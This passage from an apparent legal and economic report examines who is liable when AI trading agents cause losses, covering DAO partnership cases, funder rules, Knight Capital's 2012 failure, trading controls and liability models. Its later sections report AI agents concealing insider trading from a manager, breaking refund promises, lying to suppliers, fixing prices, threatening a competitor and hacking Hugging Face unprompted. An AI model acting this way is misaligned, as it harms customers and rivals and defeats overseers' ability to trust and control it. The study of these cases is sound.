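The firms objected that none of them controlled Lido. Chhabria replied that partners need only share a right to take part in management. If the three firms are partners, each is liable for the full judgment, though perhaps not for anything Lido did before that firm joined, and each can seek contribution from the others.

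The order decided only that the case could continue. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Chhabria left Samuels free to bring Robot Ventures back if evidence showed that it had been active. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a law firm's critique, points out that a defendant cannot disprove an alleged intention to take part until later, and that many settle before then to avoid the cost.

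The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that if every token carries a vote, it is unclear what separates a partner from any other tokenholder. Token buyers could take on unlimited liability, and fear of that would put them off. Robot's dismissal suggests that buying tokens is not enough by itself to make someone a partner. However, Chhabria set no threshold between a single vote and Paradigm's role, and said that evidence might later show a partnership of only the founders or of everyone who held LDO.

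The case has moved slowly since. In January 2025 the law firm Susman Godfrey asked to help lead it, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*. Duane Morris (2025) reports that in September the court refused to send the dispute to private arbitration because the request came after many months of litigation. In October a federal appeals court ruled the same way in a similar case over Compound, a crypto lending platform. The defendants in that case include Andreessen Horowitz, Paradigm and Bain Capital Ventures, according to Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed*. Neither ruling decided whether an investor was a partner.

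### Ooki and Uniswap

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, sued Ooki DAO in September 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. It named the DAO as an association of the tokenholders who voted, and did not name its investors individually. Nobody defended the DAO in court, partly because anyone who did might have been treated as a member. The CFTC won by default on June 8, 2023, and the court imposed a penalty of $643,542. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that a default judgment has limited value as precedent.

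Investors did face a private lawsuit over bZx DAO, Ooki's predecessor, after a hacker stole customers' cryptocurrency. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court let the customers pursue a negligence claim against alleged partners, including two investment firms. The customers argued that every token holder was a partner, a broader theory than Samuels's. Their case is closer than *Lido* to an ordinary claim over an AI agent, because it alleges negligence rather than failure to register a security. But the plaintiffs were customers of the platform, whereas the buyers in the token case were strangers to the deployer.

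The investors in Uniswap, a crypto exchange that runs on software, did better. People who had lost money on scam tokens could not identify the issuers, so they sued the exchange's developers and its backers, including Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Union Square Ventures. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the federal securities claims in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* in August 2023. An appeals court upheld that decision but told Failla to consider the state-law claims, according to Perkins Coie. The last state-law claims were against Uniswap Labs, which develops the exchange, and its founder, Hayden Adams. Failla dismissed them for good on March 2, 2026, according to The Block's *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action* (2026).

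Lido had issued the token that Samuels bought, while strangers had issued the scam tokens on Uniswap. Chhabria compared the claim against Uniswap to suing the New York Stock Exchange over a listed company's fraud. By the same logic, someone who helps run one trading agent faces a greater risk of liability than someone who invests in a general tool that thousands of deployers use.

### Control, assistance and entrustment

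US securities law makes anyone who controls a violator liable alongside it. Control means the power to direct management and policies, through shares, a contract or other means. A funder that owns most of the deployer's shares would usually have that power, while one with 5% and no board seat usually would not. A controlling funder has a defense under the Securities Act of 1933 if it did not know, and had no reason to know, the facts behind the violation. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, it has to show that it acted in good faith and did not induce the violation to avoid liability.

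This route currently covers few AI agents. The agent's victims must have bought or sold securities, and SEC staff said in February 2025 that memecoins generally are not securities. The funder can also be liable as a controller only if someone has broken the law. Securities fraud requires intent or recklessness, which is as hard to show here as in a deceit claim.

A funder can also be liable for aiding and abetting someone else's wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group had used their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, and letting the group use services open to everyone fell short of that. The family also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with the group,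 but did not say how much, and the Court noted that it could have been as little as $50. Croke Fairchild (2026) sees the same reasoning in Failla's final ruling on Uniswap.

The Court treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so more substantial help makes it easier to infer guilty participation. An agent's main funder helps a great deal, but it must still know about the wrong to be liable. Suppose a funder and a deployer both learn that their agent made money from a false announcement, and the funder then doubles the agent's budget. If the agent makes another false announcement, the deployer has probably committed deceit through recklessness, and the funder has probably aided it. If neither had learned of the first announcement's falsity, the funder would not be liable.

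Negligent entrustment makes a person liable for giving something to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. It does not require knowledge of a particular wrong. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), a woman gave her grandnephew money to buy a car, and there was evidence that she knew he had no license, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and drugs. He crashed, and Vermont's highest court held that a jury could find her liable even though she had supplied only the money. Courts in some other states require the defendant to have owned or controlled the car.

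By analogy, a funder who gives $300,000 to a deployer whose last two agents defrauded people has been careless. But the Restatement of Torts limits this rule to physical harm, so the victims of a third fraud would face the usual bar on recovering purely financial losses.

### A company with no people in it

A deployer or funder could also try to put a company between itself and the agent's victims, and then leave the company. The law professor Shawn Bayern described in 2014 how this might work with a limited liability company (LLC), a common form of US business. A founder registers the LLC and writes an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever the software decides. The founder then transfers the money to the LLC and resigns as its only member. If the LLC survives the resignation, it owns the wallet, can sign contracts and can be sued, although no human owns or manages it.

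Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set time, often 90 days. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this rule in some states, and that two such companies could instead own each other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagrees and thinks courts would not accept a company without members. No court has settled the question.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control a company under current law, but considered this dangerous. Prison would not deter such a company, and it could move its money and a copy of its software to a new company before its victims reached court. LoPucki also doubted that states would prevent this. They compete to attract companies and generally do not ask who controls them, so a founder turned away by one state could register in another.

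The main objection to this arrangement is that it limits liability when nobody is responsible for the conduct. In an ordinary company, limited liability protects the owners, but a manager who lies to customers is still personally liable for the lie. If an agent runs the company and lies, its victims can claim only what the company holds. In the token case that would be $300,000, because the deployer's own $100,000 would be out of reach unless a court found the deployer careless in setting up the company. Bayern's arrangement does have one advantage for victims, because they could sue the company, whereas nobody can sue a wallet without a legal owner.

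People may control a fund that officially has no human managers. ai16z launched in October 2024 as a venture fund with an AI agent as its main decision-maker, and later took the name ElizaOS. In April 2026, a class action on behalf of tokenholders accused its founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders of controlling it themselves. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Walters called the claim ridiculous but said the project could not afford to fight it. The team settled by handing over its remaining treasury and available funds, so no court decided who had been in control.

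### Whether funders should pay

The main argument for making funders pay is that shielding them from liability can make a harmful agent worth funding. Suppose a funder puts $300,000 into an agent. The agent has a 90% chance of earning the funder $200,000, and a 10% chance of losing the $300,000 and costing strangers $2,000,000 that the deployer cannot pay. The funder expects to gain $150,000, and the strangers expect to lose $200,000. The agent therefore does more harm than good on average, but the funder still has a financial reason to go ahead.

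Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman made a similar argument about companies in 1991. A bank can charge a risky company more interest, but the people a company injures never get to negotiate. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay for a company's torts in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 10% of the shares would pay 10% of any damages the company could not pay.

The argument against funder liability is that most funders know little about what an agent does and would stop giving money if they had to answer for it. Suppose 300 people each donate $1,000 to an agent that has a 1% chance of leaving $1,600,000 in unpaid losses. The average cost of that risk is about $53 per donor. But if each donor were liable for the whole loss, a wealthy donor could have to pay all of it. Proportionate liability would reduce this to $5,333, which is still more than five times the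 gift. Donors have no profits to offset the risk, so many would reasonably stop giving, even to agents that do useful work.

This objection is weaker for a funder with a large share of the profits, who can price in the risk and afford to ask questions. A legislature would also have to consider how a funder could profit from a payment, even one called a gift. Someone who already owns a token could "give" money to an agent that promotes it and profit as much as any investor.

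### Liability that rises with control and profit

A middle rule would make funders pay more as their control and share of the profits grow. For example, a funder could have to pay a percentage of the unpaid loss equal to its share of the agent's profits, plus 20 percentage points if it can veto the agent's actions. A donor without a veto would pay nothing. An investor with 30% of the profits would pay 30% of that loss without a veto and 50% with one.

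Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an unpaid loss of $1,600,000. Without a veto, the investor expects to pay $9,600 a year. If using a veto would halve the chance of loss, the investor expects to pay $8,000, so it has a reason to take the veto. But if the veto would only cut the chance to 1.5%, the investor expects to pay $12,000 and will refuse the veto, even though using it would save the victims $8,000 a year on average. Under these percentages, a veto has to remove more than 40% of the risk before the investor wants it. The rule would therefore reward many funders for declining a veto.

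*Lido* creates a similar incentive for investors to promise less help. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz remained defendants largely because of their public statements about how much they would help. Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that even posting in a DAO's forum could now make someone liable. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented from the agency's approach to Ooki partly because she thought making people liable for voting would discourage good governance.

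Business law has long dealt with this problem. A limited partner puts money into a partnership and is normally liable only for that sum, but under the traditional rule, limited partners who took part in control lost this protection. Britain's Limited Partnerships Act of 1907 still has a version of the rule. The drafters of the US model law dropped it in 2001, by which time the owners of an LLC could help manage it without losing their protection.

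A better version would reduce a funder's liability if it required oversight. The investor with 30% of the profits might pay 30% of the loss if it required no oversight, but only 10% if it insisted on reports, a spending limit and human approval of public posts. Some funders would then add conditions that nobody enforced, so a court would have to check whether they had read the reports and acted on them. A funder that read the reports would also be more likely to know about a fraud, and would risk liability for aiding it if it kept paying.

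Liability could also depend on how much a funder gave, regardless of how much control they had. From the 1860s until the 1930s, shareholders in US national banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. The economist Richard Grossman found in 2001 that banks in states with double liability generally took fewer risks than those in states with ordinary limited liability, though the difference disappeared in periods of widespread financial distress. If the same rule applied to agents, someone who gave $300,000 could owe up to another $300,000, while someone who gave $20 could owe only another $20. Funders could not reduce their liability by knowing less about the agent.

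### The token case with different funders

The partnership, control and aiding rules all require someone else to have committed a wrong. If the deployer is not liable for the false announcement, neither is its partner. The table therefore assumes that a court has held the deployer liable for $2,000,000, for example under an employer's rule, and that the buyers have collected $400,000. It shows how much of the remaining $1,600,000 the funder might owe.

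| Funder's terms | Current US law | Middle rule, with 20 points for a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Gift without conditions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Loan at fixed interest, with no say | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30% of the shares in the deployer's company, with no say beyond its votes | Nothing | $480,000 |
| Tokens worth 10% of the profits, with votes it uses to guide the agent | Possibly all of it, as a partner | $160,000 |
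| 30% of the profits, with no say | Probably nothing, because it does not help to run the business | $480,000 |
| 30% of the profits, a veto and joint control of strategy | Probably all of it, as a partner | $800,000 |

In the original facts, the funder had no say over the agent. If it also took no share of the profits, its money was a gift, and it would owe nothing under either rule. But under double liability, it would owe another $300,000, and the buyers would recover $700,000 in total, or 35% of their loss.

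If the funder had made a loan, the buyers could do even worse than with a gift, because the funder would compete with them for the same money. A lender with a valid claim on the wallet as collateral could take the entire $300,000 and leave the buyers with the deployer's $100,000. A lender without collateral would usually have to share the money with the buyers in a bankruptcy. The buyers would then collect about $348,000 and the funder about $52,000.

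## Who can prevent the harm

Making a party pay for an agent's losses prevents harm only if that party could have prevented or limited them, and the rules discussed so far differ on who could. Keeper and employer rules assume that the deployer can restrain the agent, product liability assumes that the developer can correct it, and funder liability assumes that money brings influence. Stock markets have used automated trading for decades, so their failures are some of the best evidence on who can stop a program once it goes wrong.

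### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US brokerage firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of orders by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained code for an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

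In July 2012, Knight installed a new function that used the same on-off setting as Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it did not register that customers' orders had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

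Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers started running Power Peg too. After about 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average. They built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. If reaching the limit had blocked further orders, the router would have stopped almost at once. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. They also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

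Ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the US rule on trading controls, according to the SEC (2013). In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

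Knight was both system provider and deployer, and the SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have been enough to prevent the loss. Human supervision alone did not prevent it, even though staff were watching the screen throughout. A deployer who promises to watch a fast-moving agent may be no more able to prevent harm than Knight's staff were, unless the agent stops automatically at a limit.

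### The controls that trading firms must have

Knight broke the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), set out in *risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including when a customer trades through the broker's connection. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks like a mistake, or if it is a duplicate. Each firm must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

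The broker must generally maintain these controls itself. If a customer connects an AI agent to a brokerage account, the firm that sends the agent's orders to the exchange therefore cannot leave the limits to the customer. That firm is then also in a position to stop the agent, even though it did not build the agent and does not set its goals.

The European Union has similar rules in Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on investment markets. Article 17 covers investment firms whose algorithms decide such things as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that trades shares for such a firm fits this description. Firms must tell their regulator that they use algorithmic trading, and a detailed regulation from 2017 sets out the controls they need:

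- **Testing.** The firm tests the algorithm away from the live market. When it first goes live, the firm limits how much it can trade and on how many exchanges.
- **Limits.** The system blocks orders that are too large or too far from the market price. It also disables a strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times, until a designated person turns it back on.
- **Monitoring.** Staff watch trading in real time, and automatic alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event.
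- **Kill switch.** The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.

The limit on repetition would have suited Knight's fault, because its Power Peg code filled the same orders over and over. The limits on first use also matter for AI agents, which may behave differently with real money than in a test.

But these controls mainly catch programs that trade too much or at strange prices. In the token case, the agent's purchases totaled at most $300,000, which many firms would allow. The harm came from a false announcement, and a kill switch that cancels orders cannot withdraw a statement the public has already read. No broker had a duty to check the agent's orders, because the deployer traded from a crypto wallet and the US and EU rules apply to licensed firms that trade securities and similar products.

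### How regulators apply the controls to AI agents

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents instead of writing new ones. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, considers its rules to apply regardless of the technology used, so a firm must supervise an AI agent under the same rule that covers its other business. In its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025), FINRA warns that agents may exceed their authority and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and where to require human approval.

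The report also suggests logging a model's inputs and outputs, and which version the firm used and when. After a loss, experts would need these logs to rerun the agent and work out the cause.

FINRA's report for 2027 is more specific. It suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. These suggestions are not binding, and some firms are beginning to explore agents that design trading strategies and carry out the trades, according to *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official.

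In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change consumer finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have in relation to an AI system. An operator uses the AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant gets recommendations from it but makes the decision. An approver authorizes actions the AI has prepared. An observer only monitors the AI while it acts within agreed limits.

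The Senior Managers Regime makes named managers at financial firms personally accountable for taking "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in their area. Mills thinks it works well for the first three of these roles but becomes harder to apply to approvers. For observers, it may be difficult to show that anyone had meaningful control. A manager can explain why they approved a loan more easily than why an agent made thousands of small decisions that nobody reviewed.

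Mills would keep the regime and have the FCA clarify what reasonable steps are at each level. Firms would have to test agents before and after launch, and detect when an agent goes outside its limits. An agent that acts for a consumer would need a verifiable mandate that states what it may do and how the consumer can withdraw its authority. Mills is more cautious about the FCA's own use of AI and recommends that it stop short of the observer level.

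The FCA's leadership decides whether to adopt these recommendations. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes that the review does not cover wholesale markets, where professional firms trade with each other, except where they affect consumers. The Senior Managers Regime would probably not apply to an unlicensed person who runs an agent from a crypto wallet.

Mills also identifies a risk that no single deployer can control. Many firms may rely on the same model, and an update could slightly change how it behaves at all of them. The change at each firm might be too small to prompt an investigation, even if the combined harm is large. The developer knows when it changed the model, and a regulator can compare results across firms, so either could detect the problem sooner than a deployer.

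### When nobody intended to manipulate the market

Market manipulation means creating a false impression of the supply, demand or price of something people trade. In US law, whether conduct counts as manipulation often depends on the trader's intent, because the same trades can be honest or dishonest.

In spoofing, for example, a trader places large buy orders, other traders take them as a sign of demand, and the price rises. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the large orders. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time as prices change, so US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it.

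When a person designs a program, its design can prove that person's intent. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the first criminal conviction for spoofing. Michael Coscia had hired a programmer to build the software that placed his orders, and the programmer testified that Coscia wanted certain orders to act like a decoy.

An AI agent might find the same strategy by itself. Suppose a deployer tells an agent to maximize profit, and the agent discovers that prices tend to rise after it places large buy orders and that canceling them costs nothing. The agent then starts to spoof, though the deployer didn't ask for it and doesn't know about it. The programmer in *Coscia* could describe the instructions, but a witness in this case could truthfully testify only that the agent was told to maximize profit.

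In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human instructing them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks how regulators would respond to a similar incident in the securities markets. US securities fraud requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, and Hall asks what could replace it when no person is behind the crime.

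One possible replacement is a test of what the responsible person should have known. The EU already uses this test for some kinds of manipulation. Its Market Abuse Regulation prohibits spreading false or misleading information about a financial instrument if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was. MiCA, the EU's law on crypto-assets, has a similar ban for tokens that trade, or are the subject of an application to trade, on a regulated crypto platform.

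If the token case had happened in the EU and the token were covered, a regulator could argue that the deployer ought to have known the announcement was false, because a quick look at the exchange's website would have shown it. The deployer would reply that it neither saw nor published the announcement. The regulator's argument would be stronger if the deployer could have required approval for posts. Even if the regulator imposed a fine, the buyers' right to compensation would depend on national law.

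The other approach is to punish a firm for lacking controls rather than for manipulation. The SEC had to show only that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that Knight meant to disrupt the market. Similarly, a regulator could penalize a firm that let an agent trade without testing it for spoofing or monitoring its canceled orders. The regulator would not have to prove that software had an intention, but this approach works only against firms that already have a duty to maintain such controls.

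### Trading programs that learn to collude

Even good controls at each firm may miss harm that arises between agents. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) by simulating a market in which several trading programs privately learned what an asset was worth and repeatedly chose how much of it to trade. The programs used reinforcement learning, trying different order sizes and increasingly choosing the ones that had earned the most. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

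The programs nevertheless learned to trade less aggressively than competition would require, and made higher profits as a result. For example, suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and that their purchases push up the price. If each buys 1,000 shares, they pay $108 a share and earn $2,000 each. If each buys only 500, they pay $104 a share and earn $3,000 each, but the people who sell to them get $4 less per share.

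Each trader could earn more in the short run by ceasing to cooperate. If one buys 1,000 while the other buys 500, the price is $106 and the larger buyer earns $4,000. Cooperation can therefore last only if something discourages traders from abandoning it.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes two ways the programs came to collude. In some markets, they learned to punish each other by trading aggressively whenever the price suggested that another program had done so, which wiped out the gain from trading aggressively first. This happened only when prices were not too efficient and the programs' information advantage was not too large.

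In other markets, the programs colluded because they shared a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive order can lose money through bad luck, and a program that then stops placing such orders cannot learn that they are usually profitable. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all become too cautious. This kind of collusion persisted even in efficient markets and did not require the programs to respond to one another.

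Experiments on product pricing suggest how large such effects can be and how quickly they can develop. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, pricing programs typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would bring, but they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn how. The programs in Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a newer learning method and could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, they learned punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable.

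These markets are simplified. Frick's had two identical sellers and perfectly predictable demand, while real markets have more competitors and more noise. Language models also don't start from random trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents built on GPT-4 quickly settled on high prices in a simulated market. The agents charged less when reminded that lower prices usually sell more units.

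The reminder shows that a deployer's instructions can influence collusion. But the deployer may not realize anything needs correcting, because no single order looks wrong and it cannot see what other firms' agents have learned. A developer could test for collusion before release by running many copies of its model in the same simulated market, and an exchange or regulator could look for it in real trading data. US antitrust law offers little help to traders who received worse prices, because price-fixing requires an agreement and these programs never made one.

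### Language models that run businesses and trade

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn ran an early test of dishonesty in a trading agent. They had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio for a struggling company. The model received an inside tip about a merger and a reminder that management disapproved of insider trading. It traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs, and then usually hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, so the test shows only that the problem is not new.

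AI agents showed a good deal of incompetence in tests in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's funds fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

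In a second phase, newer models ran the shop, and it became mostly profitable. Anthropic reported that one of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the agent research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive, but this was less successful, and that agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

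In the fall of 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade crypto contracts without human intervention for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60%. All the models received the same instructions and market data, so the choice of model may have mattered a great deal, though two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck. Nof1 both funded and deployed the models, and it limited its possible loss to the money it put in each account.

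A different concern with the more capable models of 2026 is that some of them make money by treating other people badly. In February 2026, Andon Labs gave Claude Opus 4.6 $500 to run a simulated vending machine business for a year and told it to do whatever it took to maximize its final bank balance. It finished with about $8,000 on average, well ahead of earlier models.

Some of the profit came from dishonesty. The agent promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it. It falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. In April, Anthropic's report on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, described an early version that made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies unless the competitor set the prices the agent wanted.

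The results may overstate how badly such models would behave with real customers. Opus 4.6 sometimes showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation, where lying harms nobody, and the instruction to do whatever it took encouraged ruthless behavior. But a deployer's instruction to "grow the wallet" is almost as open-ended. Because developers can run similar simulations before release, the tests also weaken any claim that they could not have foreseen an agent lying to make money.

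### What each party could have changed

The table shows what each party could realistically have done in these cases.

| Case | Developer | Deployer | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | No outside developer was involved | Checked the eighth server; connected the limit to the router; told staff when to disconnect it | Little, because shareholders could not see the fault |
| Colluding programs | Tested many copies together; varied how they learn | Changed the instructions, if it knew of the problem | Compared the agents' trading, if it funded several |
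| Office shop | Made the model less eager to please customers | Required price checks; capped discounts | Limited the starting money |
| Vending simulation | Trained the model to stay honest when told to maximize profit | Gave narrower instructions; compared promised refunds with payments | Required reports on complaints as well as profits |

In most of these cases, the deployer could have stopped the loss most directly, usually without needing to understand how the model worked. A connected limit or a list of unpaid refunds would have been enough. The developer had more influence over how often agents misbehave across all deployers, and it may be the only party in the chain that can test how copies of its model affect each other.

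In the token case, the deployer's best chance to prevent the harm came before the announcement went out. Requiring a person to approve any public statement about a token would probably have prevented the whole loss, as long as that person checked the exchange's website. Stopping the agent ten minutes later might have kept it from selling, but people would have continued to buy on the false news until someone corrected it.

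If the deployer had no approval feature, the system provider could have supplied one. The developer could have tested the model with a wallet and a simulated social media account, and trained it further if it invented news. The developer could have done much less during the incident. The text of the announcement passed through its servers, but so did millions of other requests, and the developer did not know whether the exchange had agreed to list the token.

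The funder could have limited the agent's trading by sending less money, but this would have done little for the buyers. With $30,000 instead of $300,000, the agent could have bought only a tenth as many tokens at the same price, but its announcement would still have reached the same people, who might have lost nearly as much. To protect them, the funder would have had to make human approval of public posts a condition of the money. Once it had sent $300,000 with no conditions and no right to reports, it had no practical way to prevent the loss.

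## Which rules lead deployers to keep their agents overseeable

An agent is overseeable if someone records its actions and a responsible person can understand them and stop or reverse them in time. Reviewers and records cost money, and a deployer that expects to pay nothing for the harm its agent causes has little financial reason to buy them. Liability can provide that reason, although some liability rules make oversight less attractive than no oversight.

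### Care, activity and what a court can observe

The standard economic comparison of strict liability and negligence comes from the economist Steven Shavell, first in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and later in a broader survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). In the basic model, people care only about average costs and benefits, and lawsuits cost nothing. An injurer spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident causes harm *h*, the expected cost to society is

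*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible.

In the token case, suppose the deployer can afford to pay $2,000,000 in damages. Without oversight, its agent has a 10% chance each year of making a false announcement that costs buyers that amount. A reviewer, activity logs and a way to stop the agent would together cost $30,000 a year and reduce the chance to 2%. Expected harm would fall by $160,000 a year, from $200,000 to $40,000. The table assumes that buyers can recover purely financial losses and always prove their case, and that a court would regard this oversight as reasonable care.

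| Rule | Deployer's expected cost without oversight | Deployer's expected cost with oversight | Deployer's choice | Buyers' expected uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $30,000 | No oversight | $200,000 |
| Negligence | $200,000 | $30,000 | Oversight | $40,000 |
| Strict liability | $200,000 | $70,000 | Oversight | $0 |

Negligence and strict liability both lead the deployer to buy oversight, but only strict liability also discourages a careful deployer from running too many agents, which is one argument for a keeper's rule. If an injurer engages in an activity *z* times and gains *b*(*z*) from it, society's net benefit is

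*b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*)

Under strict liability, the injurer bears every part of this cost, whereas under negligence a careful injurer pays only for *x*.

Suppose a deployer's first agent would earn $150,000 a year, its second $90,000, its third $50,000 and its fourth $20,000. Each agent costs society $70,000, made up of $30,000 for oversight and $40,000 in remaining expected harm. Only the first two agents are therefore worth running, and a strictly liable deployer would stop at two. Under negligence, the deployer pays only the $30,000 for oversight, so it would run a third agent, gaining $20,000 and leaving society $20,000 worse off.

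A court also needs less information to apply strict liability than to apply negligence. Under strict liability it has to observe only the harm, whereas under negligence it also has to work out the best level of care and find out what the defendant did. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court usually cannot determine this, so negligence law gives the driver no reason to check it often enough, whereas strict liability does.

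A court may be able to see that an AI agent's deployer had an approval step but not how carefully the reviewer read the posts. Suppose a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading costs $5,000 a year and leaves the chance of harm at 9%. If a court could not tell this reviewer from a careful one, a deployer liable only for negligence would hire the careless reviewer and pay nothing more. With the same reviewer, a strictly liable deployer would expect to pay another $180,000 in damages, so it would prefer real oversight at a total of $70,000.

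Victims can also affect the risk. Token buyers, for example, can check an exchange's website or buy less. Shavell shows that no rule based only on how careful each side was can make both sides choose the right amount of activity. Injurers do too much of the risky activity under negligence, and victims do too much under strict liability, even if careless victims lose their claim. Making injurers pay the state while victims bear their own losses would solve both problems but leave victims uncompensated. When an agent publishes to strangers who do not know an agent wrote the post, controlling the deployer's activity probably matters more than controlling the victims', which favors strict liability.

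American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring an activity to be uncommon is a serious mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity. Under this requirement, courts would have less reason to apply strict liability to AI agents as more firms ran them, even though total harm would rise.

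### When logs become evidence

The basic model assumes that an injurer pays whenever it causes harm. In practice, victims have to prove their case, and the deployer's own logs may be their best evidence. The law professor Jennifer Arlen described this problem for companies in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) and developed it with Reinier Kraakman in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Monitoring employees reduces a firm's liability by deterring some wrongdoing, but it also increases that liability by making the government more likely to detect the wrongdoing that still occurs.

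In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five of a firm's employees would commit a wrong if nobody monitored them, and the government would have a one-in-five chance of detecting each wrong, so the firm would expect to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees would commit a wrong, but the government would detect half of these, so the firm would expect to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Larger fines would make monitoring even less attractive.

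Something similar can happen in the token case under strict liability. Suppose buyers can prove in 20% of cases that the agent caused their loss if there are no logs, and in 90% of cases if there are.

| Deployer's conduct | Chance of harm | Chance that buyers prove their case | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight or logs | 10% | 20% | $40,000 |
| Oversight with logs | 2% | 90% | $36,000 |
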